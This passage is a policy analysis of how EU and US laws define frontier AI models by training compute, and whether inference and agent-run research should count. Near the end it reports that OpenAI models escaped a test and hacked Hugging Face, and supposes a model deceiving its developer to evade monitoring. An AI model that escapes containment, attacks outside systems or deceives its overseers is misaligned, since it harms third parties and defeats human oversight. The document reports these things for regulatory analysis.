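Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer near the threshold could therefore be above it by one method and below it by the other. They recommend requiring both methods and using the geometric mean of the two estimates, but the Commission lets developers choose between the methods.

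### When AI agents do the research

The European Commission also excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples are failed experiments with synthetic data and exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. A team might do a hundred small training runs to find the best settings for a large one. The final model benefits from the small runs only because the researchers now know which settings to use.

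There is a practical case for this. Research on training techniques can improve many models, so there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. Counting all research and development compute could also raise totals several times over, since Epoch AI found that final training runs account for less than a quarter of spending on it.

The exclusion is harder to interpret if an AI agent does the research. Suppose an agent plans the hundred runs, studies the results and writes the code for the final run. On a literal reading, the exclusion doesn't apply because no human has learnt from the runs, so the general rule counts all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If each small run used 1 per cent as much compute as the final one, this would double the model's total. The agent's own inference would add much less. Even a billion tokens would take only 2 × 10^20 FLOP for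 an agent with 100 billion active parameters.

A developer could reply that an employee read the agent's summary and approved the settings, so a human did learn the lesson. The word "only" weakens this reply, because the agent also put the lesson directly into the code. And if an employee's approval were enough, any developer could keep the exclusion by having someone approve the agent's work. The annex doesn't settle the point, though the Commission noted that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

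The test that Erben and colleagues propose avoids this problem. It counts a computation only if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Who runs the experiment doesn't matter, so an agent's research is left out of the total, as a person's is. This test is much easier to apply, but automated research may become an important way of converting compute into better models, and a total that leaves it out would then be a poorer guide to what a model can do.

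### Inference in the Code of Practice

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its developer must consider deployment inference. Developers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they meet their duties under the Act, or they can meet those duties in other ways. In the Code's safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) recognise that the compute available at inference time affects what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

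The most direct rule is in Appendix 3.2, which requires signatories to test their models with methods that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", meaning the risk of failing to bring out a model's abilities. They can do this "by adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". Test-time compute is inference compute, and scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it work through a task. The tests must at least match what likely misusers could get out of the model and how ordinary users will probably run it. Under Appendix 3.4, testing teams also need enough compute for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs".

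The Code doesn't specify how many tokens to use in tests. For hacking, AISI's results point to tens of millions per task, which almost any criminal can afford. A developer that stopped its hacking tests at a million tokens would find it hard to argue that it had matched misusers' abilities.

Published reports show some movement in this direction. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' reports with Appendix 3.2. It found that the hacking tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had flexible token limits. In some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic gave the model five attempts and reported whether any succeeded. Five attempts is a small number if someone could easily check the answers and keep trying.

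Another part of the Code comes close to an inference trigger. Before releasing a model, signatories must send the Commission a report explaining why its risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, they must update the report if they have reason to think this explanation no longer holds. One example is a material change in capabilities through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must complete a new risk assessment before offering the changed model to customers. A company that let its model reason for ten times as long on each task might therefore have to repeat the full assessment, even without further training. However, the company itself judges whether the change is material.

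Signatories must also run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Measure 1.2 suggests defining these by "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances". (Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools.) A developer could, for instance, commit to retesting its model whenever the usual token budget per task doubles. Developers choose their own trigger points but must describe and justify them in the safety framework they give the Commission.

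The reports can also help with the problem of automated research. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to describe how they use a model to develop other models, and how they plan to use AI to improve that model over the next six months. This lets the Commission learn how much of a developer's research is done by agents, whether or not it decides to count the agents' compute.

All of this applies only to models already in the class. The Code can lead the developer of a large model to test it with a realistic inference budget, but it doesn't cover a smaller model that becomes dangerous only with such a budget.

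### Designation below the threshold

The second route in Article 51 lets the Commission place a model in the class whatever its training compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users, but not its inference compute. But benchmark results depend on how much inference the tester allows, so the Commission could designate a model that performs at the highest level only when it reasons for a long time.

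The legal standard makes this difficult. A designated model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which also improve with more inference. The Llama model with 3 billion parameters that beat one with 405 billion would not have qualified, because it won only on mathematics and the larger model was no longer the best available. A small model with dangerous hacking skill but ordinary abilities in everything else might not qualify either, unless the Commission relied on its impact.

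Designation also comes late. A developer can predict before training that its model will cross the threshold, and must then notify the Commission. Designation requires the Commission or the panel to notice the model first, and the developer's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. Few people are available to look for such models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, just before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

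Erben and colleagues nevertheless rely on designation to catch capable models below the threshold. They accept that techniques that use extra inference compute may let smaller models reach advanced capabilities. But they expect people to apply these techniques downstream, after the developer has finished its work, and so consider them "outside the purview of compute thresholds aimed at model developers". They acknowledge that a figure combining training and inference compute could be useful in some contexts.

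This argument works for open-weight models, whose developers can't control how long other people run them. It is less convincing for models available only through the developer's own service, because the developer decides how long the model may reason, charges more for longer reasoning and could limit it if a regulator asked.

### Changing the threshold

Article 51(3) lets the European Commission change the threshold without a new law from the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission can do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless either body objects. It can also add benchmarks and indicators to keep up with technology. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. The Commission had not used this power when it issued its guidelines in July 2025.

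Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They think it should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the 10^25 threshold includes older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold would cover more models each year. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. The width of that range is little help in choosing a threshold, but even 25 models would be a lot of work for a unit of 36 people.

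The drafters of the Code's safety chapter had a similar concern. In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, they said they had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They thought the threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed and only a handful of models exceeded it, but doubted it would remain so.

As training methods become more efficient, developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues reject lowering it because that would bring in many old models, and they again prefer to use designation for the exceptions. They also say a compute threshold would fail altogether if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them through post-training that needs little compute. Capabilities could then rise a long way while training compute hardly changed.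 They saw no sign of this in 2025.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would make the treatment of inference more important. The model in the 15-trillion-token example would be far below the new threshold with or without its synthetic data, as would many stronger models. On tests of reasoning, extra inference can make up for about a tenfold difference in training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP might therefore perform some tasks as well as one trained with well over 10^26 FLOP, but it could enter the systemic-risk class only by designation.

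The Commission could also use its powers to introduce an inference trigger. Changing the number in Article 51(2) would still only adjust a threshold for training compute, but the power to add indicators is broader, and Article 52(4) lets the Commission update the criteria in Annex XIII. It could add a model's performance at a large inference budget, or the budget itself, as a ground for designation. This would not require a new law, though Parliament or the Council could block the change.

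## US laws from the 2023 executive order to the state acts

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, regulate advanced AI models, and each state's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Only the legislatures can change that threshold or extend the laws to new kinds of model, whereas the European Commission can extend the EU's law itself. The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used it. None of these five texts counts inference after a model's release towards the threshold.

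| Text | Status | Training threshold | Post-training | Cost or revenue test | Who can change the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Not mentioned | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | 10^26 | Separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Training cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | A state agency, from 2027 |
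| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Included | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Legislature |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 | Included | Same as SB 53 | Legislature |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Main duties start in January 2028 | 10^26 | Included | Same as SB 53 | Legislature |

### The executive order

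Biden's order required companies to tell the federal government about their plans for training very large models, how they protected the models from theft and how the models performed in safety tests. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations but didn't say whether fine-tuning counted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. A lower threshold for one dangerous field is a simple way to cover specialised models that a general threshold would miss, but none of the state acts adopted one.

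The order also required reports on large computing clusters. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes the requirement as applying to a single data centre with fast internal networking and a top speed of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. The order referred to capacity for training, but the same chips can run inference for customers. At a tenth of its top speed, such a cluster could produce 50 million tokens a second from a model with 100 billion active parameters. The reports would therefore have shown the government where a great deal of inference could happen, but not how much inference was taking place.

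Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs* that the government meant to revise these thresholds after consultation. The Secretary of Commerce could have done so without Congress, and in principle could have added a condition about inference. But a president can also revoke an executive order without Congress, and President Trump revoked this one on returning to office. A Treasury rule that took effect the same month restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. Its thresholds, which range from 10^23 to 10^25 operations, also count only training compute.

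### SB 1047

SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Training runs of that size already cost close to $100 million, so at first the two tests would have covered much the same models. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have exempted more and more models above 10^26 operations.

A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The original developer would have remained responsible for models fine-tuned below that threshold, and for copies of its model that others combined with other software, as makers of agent products do.

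The bill's duties were heavier than those in any later state act. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. These companies would have had to identify any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model and ask about its purpose. Because the check depended on the amount of compute, a customer who used that much to serve a chatbot would have faced the same questions. This was the closest any of the five texts came to a rule on aggregate inference compute, though it would have led only to an identity check.

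In his veto message, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. The objection also applies to a smaller model that becomes dangerous when it reasons for a long time. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but much lighter duties.

### One definition in three states

SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence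 Safety Measures Act* use the same wording.

New York's original version instead applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, and extended to smaller models distilled from large ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the amended version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amendment also removed the distillation clause. This matters for inference because distillation can teach a small model to reason at length with little compute. The original version could have covered such a model even if its own training compute was far below 10^26.

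The shared definition covers some inference before release, since "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes generating the model's attempts. The acts don't mention synthetic data, which the EU's rules usually count, so a developer could argue that generating it is neither a training run nor a modification of a model. For now this gap is small compared with the threshold. The data generation in the European example took the developer over the EU's threshold, but its 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be only 3 per cent of the American one.

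The acts count the compute used to make "other material modifications" to a model. Letting a released model reason for ten times as long could well be a material modification, but changing that setting uses almost no compute, and the acts don't count the compute customers then use for longer answers.

### What the acts require

All three acts have two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a frontier model or starts to. It must publish a short report on each new model, covering, for example, the model's intended uses, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage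 in one incident. The fines for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no such fine for failing to publish or report.

The states differ mainly in how closely they supervise developers. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Those two states also require large developers to register and share the cost of administering the law. Illinois goes furthest by requiring an annual independent audit from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is the first such requirement in any state.

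Inference matters to several of these duties, although it doesn't affect who has them. Developers must publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large developers decide in their frameworks what counts as substantial, and could include a large increase in the token budget. They must also regularly summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This duty covers a developer that runs thousands of agents on its own research, but doesn't require it to report how much compute the agents use.

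None of the acts sets a standard for how much inference compute to allow in safety tests, not even a general one like that in the EU's Code of Practice. A developer in California could stop its hacking tests at a million tokens and still comply, unless its framework promised more. Such a promise would be binding, because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If it promised to retest its model whenever the usual inference budget doubled, it would create an enforceable inference trigger. It could later remove the trigger if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

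Leaving so much to developers is deliberate. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. Companies decide how to manage risks and disclose their reasons, and the state checks their claims.

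This is a good argument for flexible duties but a weaker one for a threshold that ignores inference. If the purpose is to gather evidence, the state needs it most where training compute is becoming a worse guide to risk. Under the current definition, California will receive detailed reports on the largest models and may learn little about smaller ones that rely on long reasoning. Singer and colleagues list which companies to cover among the decisions the state still has to make.

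### A reasoning model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer trains a reasoning model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, including all its reinforcement learning, and lets customers run it on tasks for as long as they like. European law would presume that the model poses systemic risk, but none of the five American texts would cover it, because each requires more than 10^26 FLOP.

Another 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring the model under the three state acts, but using the same amount of compute to serve customers would have no legal effect. If the model had 100 billion active parameters and as much traffic as Google's API had in October 2026, serving customers would use that much compute in about five and a half days.

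The result is the same if the developer also has a larger model that the acts cover, because a large frontier developer's framework only has to cover its frontier models, and the smaller model isn't one. California encourages developers to report serious incidents involving other models but doesn't require it. The gap is significant because a company may well offer its longest reasoning on a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

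SB 53's whistleblower rules do extend to the smaller model, because they refer to "foundation models", a category with no compute threshold, instead of frontier models. An employee who assesses safety risks can warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk from the smaller model and be protected from retaliation, but only if the company has also trained a model above 10^26. The Illinois act has similar whistleblower rules, but they define the risk in terms of frontier models only.

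### An agent product built on someone else's model

Suppose an outside firm builds an agent for finding software faults. It rents access to another company's model and adds software that lets many copies work on a job for days. The extra inference compute may make the agent much better at hacking than the model is in a chat window. But the firm hasn't trained anything, so it isn't a frontier developer under any of the three states' laws, and it wouldn't have had to report under Biden's order.

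If the model is above the threshold, its developer keeps its own duties, which include publishing any general restrictions on the model's use and reporting any serious incident it discovers, even one that happened through the outside firm's product. The firm doesn't have to tell the developer or the state about such an incident, although any member of the public may report it. The acts also exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't "materially contribute" to it. An agent's model would usually contribute a great deal, so this exclusion should rarely apply to agents.

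If the agent runs on the reasoning model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, neither company has any duties under the acts. SB 1047 wouldn't have covered this case either, since its rule on combined software applied only to copies of covered models.

The position is less clear if the firm fine-tunes the model. Suppose the original developer used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the firm adds 10^23. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, reads SB 53 as adding the two amounts, which would make the firm the developer of a frontier model. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses the open-weight Qwen models and has revenue above $500 million. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough model for customer service, it might have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. Companies may also be unable to calculate the total, because developers such as Alibaba, which makes Qwen,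 don't always disclose their training compute.

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer supports a narrower reading than Curl's. It covers someone who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. This suggests that the outside firm is not covered, since it has used only 10^23 operations itself. New York's act has the same wording, while the Illinois definition is shorter and leaves more room for Curl's reading. The narrower reading fits the purpose of these laws better, since a firm that adds less than a thousandth of the compute has little control over what the model can do. But it would also exempt a company that turned a large open-weight model into a dangerous agent with a little fine-tuning and a lot of inference.

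Curl suggests counting all the compute behind a model but limiting the duties to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exempt Airbnb and might cover the maker of a popular coding agent. SB 1047 was clearer because it set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which determined when responsibility passed from the original developer to the company that fine-tuned the model.

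### How each text can change

Across these five texts, the power to revise the definition moved from officials to legislatures. The Secretary of Commerce could have rewritten the executive order's conditions at any time. SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, according to a summary on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex. The agency could have changed the compute amounts, but covered models would still have been defined by their training.

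An earlier draft of SB 53 gave a similar power to the state's Attorney General. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed it to meet opponents' concerns. They replaced it with an annual report in which California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions. Only the Legislature can act on that advice, so Curl's statement that the department "can update this definition" is wrong.

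In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must publish an annual report from 2028 and can recommend changes to the law. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency has the same task from 2029. The New York office can also make rules to carry out the act, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It can't lower the threshold through these rules, but it could probably require developers to disclose the token budgets in their safety tests or the total inference compute they use each month. Of the three states, New York could therefore collect inference figures most quickly, though only from developers the act already covers.

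### California's review

Ord says that SB 53 leaves no room for a trigger based on capability. This is true of the law as it now operates, because no official can bring a model below 10^26 under the act, however capable it is.

But the review clause leaves room to add such a trigger. The Department of Technology must recommend changes so that "frontier model" covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", in line with new technology and research. The clause doesn't limit these recommendations to training compute. The department could recommend a test based on benchmark scores, or a lower training threshold for models that developers offer with very long reasoning.

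The clause makes some recommendations harder to justify than others. The department has to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check it. These standards favour training compute over benchmark scores or customers' total use, which a developer learns only later. But a developer knows in advance the limit it will set on each task, so a rule about that limit would be easier to defend. The goal of covering models at the frontier is another obstacle, because a small model that is dangerous only for hacking may not be at the frontier in any general sense. The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that such models might need another law.

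The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition when doing so fits the act's purposes. If Congress adopts one of the thresholds it debated in 2026, California may adopt it too.

In April 2025, before California passed SB 53, the Institute for Law & AI warned the working group whose report led to the law that inference scaling was among the developments that could make training-compute thresholds obsolete. Its *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) also stressed the need for a way to update the thresholds.

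The first review is under way. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments by 1 June 2026 on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the state's register of agency reports showed no filing as of August.

Newsom has moved towards stricter rules. In September 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the plans as reviving parts of SB 1047. The resulting recommendations, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing during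 training and deployment, and a power to order emergency shutdowns.

They also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Agents do such research through inference, so a cap would restrict some inference because of its purpose, and could apply to a project that used far too little compute to reach any threshold.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The Department of Technology's report is due the same month, so legislators could consider the new powers and the definition of a frontier model together.

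## The 2026 US dispute over a 10^25 threshold

The state acts don't cover a reasoning model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, however long it reasons. A law could cover it by counting some of its inference. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed the simpler change of lowering the threshold to 10^25 while still counting only training compute. When it endorsed California's SB 53, Anthropic had called 10^26 an "acceptable starting point" but had already warned that some powerful models might escape it.

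### Two bills and two numbers

Anthropic (2026) set out the proposal in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which describes the laws it wants governments to pass. The framework covers developers that develop models taking more than 10^25 training FLOP and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its rules for developers mention inference only once, in a requirement to secure the computers that run it. They don't specify whether training FLOP include reinforcement learning or synthetic data.

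Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

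The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It is pending in a House committee. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the state acts' threshold of 10^26 and nearly all of their wording. It counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", but not the inference that serves customers.

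| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Post-training | Not specified | Included |
| Inference after release | Not counted | Not counted |
| Smallest company with any duties | $500 million a year in AI revenue, or $1 billion a year in AI research and development | No minimum |
| Company size for heavier duties | Same as above | Over three years, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending; a higher tier starts at $5 billion and $10 billion |
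| Changes to the threshold | An agency reviews the criteria at least once a year | A Commerce Department official can only raise it |

The last row matters most for inference. The FRONTIER Act tells a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set the threshold so that it covers the models that pose catastrophic risk and no others. The Under Secretary must take into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Such advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill allows only increases, so the Under Secretary could find dangerous models below the threshold and be unable to lower it to cover them.

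The states might be unable to act either. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. California's review of its own definition could then have little effect. Anthropic's draft would override much the same state rules. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft "remarkably rigid" because only Congress could strengthen its rules, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

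One clause of the FRONTIER Act could create an inference trigger, perhaps unintentionally. Like the state acts, the bill requires a new report on a "substantially modified" frontier model, but it defines the term instead of leaving that to developers. A substantial modification is a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as adding a feature. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write detailed criteria, which could include letting a model use ten times as many tokens per task. The criteria would apply only to models already above 10^26, so the smaller reasoning model would still be outside the law.

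### McCandlish's statement

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. The models below 10^26 included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Developers usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, but McCandlish said the issue had become important enough to outweigh those reasons, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

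He concluded that compute is a less accurate guide to the frontier than outsiders assume, because many recent gains have come from better algorithms. As AI does more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up without larger training runs. He therefore wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single training runs.

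If the figures are right, the three state acts and the FRONTIER Act don't cover most of the year's Claude models. The laws still apply to Anthropic if it has trained even one model above 10^26, but its duties to publish reports and manage risks apply only to models above that threshold. The European threshold would cover any Claude model that took more than 10^25. McCandlish's disclosure is strong evidence against Erben and colleagues' advice to raise that threshold to 10^26, because some frontier models would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk.

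The statement gives no total for any model. "Most" counts small models equally with the largest ones, so the claim that some of these models advanced the frontier is more informative. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish later confirmed that the figures include post-training and reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26.

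McCandlish also gave no accounting method, and the method can determine whether a model near the threshold is covered. Suppose a model took 7 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, plus 10^25 for the steps of reinforcement learning that update its parameters. The total is 8 × 10^25, below the American threshold. If the developer kept only one attempt in ten for training, generating all the attempts took another 3.3 × 10^25. On the most natural reading of the state acts, this inference counts, which brings the total to 1.13 × 10^26, above the threshold. Models that took "considerably less" than 10^26 would stay below it whether or not this inference is counted.

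The disclosure also doesn't show how much of these models' ability depends on inference. McCandlish credits algorithms, which could mean more efficient pre-training, better reinforcement learning or methods that make long reasoning more useful. Only the last would directly support counting inference. The first two would support lowering the training threshold or testing what models can do.

The statement's example of a dangerous gap is also hard to assess. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the bill, which the company had once opposed. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left this incident outside regulation, but he also said that Anthropic doesn't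 know how much compute its rivals use.

A lower threshold alone might not have made the incident reportable. Anthropic's framework requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and an attack on a website normally causes neither. The developer might still have to report such an attack under another category, for instance if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report any loss of control, but only for models above 10^26.

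### Sacks's objection and the company-size test

The strongest opposition to the lower number came from David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. The day after Politico published the draft, Sacks asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* summarises the argument he made on 30 November. He said leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rules would reach developers of much weaker systems. He also argued that the rules would help the leading companies, because large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

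McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakened the first part of this argument. The largest models may well take 10^27 FLOP, but some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold of 10^25.

Sacks is right that a fixed threshold covers more developers over time. Many start-ups can afford the roughly $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a run of 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. A rule based on that threshold alone would cover many companies that would not be considered frontier developers.

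Anthropic's answer is the size test. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the rules should apply "only" to models above 10^25 operations from companies that meet the revenue or spending condition. A start-up that spends $7 million on a training run is far from spending $1 billion a year. For a company that does spend that much, a run of 10^25 operations would take less than 1 per cent of its budget. The size test therefore almost entirely determines which companies the law covers. The compute threshold mainly excludes large companies that build only small models.

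Despite its higher threshold, the FRONTIER Act could impose duties on more small companies than Anthropic's framework would. Under the Act, anyone who trains a model above 10^26 must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents, whatever their revenue. Under Anthropic's framework, a company below the size limits has no duties. The framework also counts only revenue from AI, while the state acts count all revenue, so it would be much less likely to cover a company like Airbnb.

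This answers most of the objection, provided any bill Congress passes keeps the size test. Some concern remains because some self-described start-ups raise and spend billions. The framework adjusts its revenue limit for inflation, but AI companies' revenues are growing far faster than prices, so the test will cover more companies each year. That seems reasonable for a law about powerful models, since a company with half a billion dollars in AI revenue can afford a safety report every six months and an outside evaluator.

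The dispute is also partly about motives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered similar criticism in August by saying the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that disadvantage frontier AI companies (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. This is a guess, since Anthropic can't see other developers' figures. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the size test makes it harder to use the law to burden small rivals.

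Safety advocates objected instead that, under the draft, evaluators wouldn't need a licence and the government would have to go to court to block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). They focused mainly on what covered developers would have to do, and much less on how a law should decide which developers to cover.

### What a lower number does about inference

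On tests of reasoning, the best-supported estimate is that extra inference can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, which happens to match the tenfold cut in the threshold. A threshold of 10^25 therefore covers the models that long reasoning could raise to the level of a 10^26 model, including the one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has to measure inference to apply it, and developers still know before training whether the law will cover them.

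A drawback is that the law also covers models that gain little from inference-time compute. Lowering the threshold only for reasoning models would avoid some of this. But a company-size test limits the unnecessary compliance costs to companies that can afford them.

The correction is harder to keep up to date. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three a year, they would offset a tenfold reduction in about two years. Reinforcement learning also makes the compute total less informative. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that training OpenAI's o1 to reason probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. That training produced a large gain in ability. The article warned that future models could far exceed the abilities a threshold was meant to capture while using a fraction of its compute.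 McCandlish's disclosure suggests that this has begun to happen.

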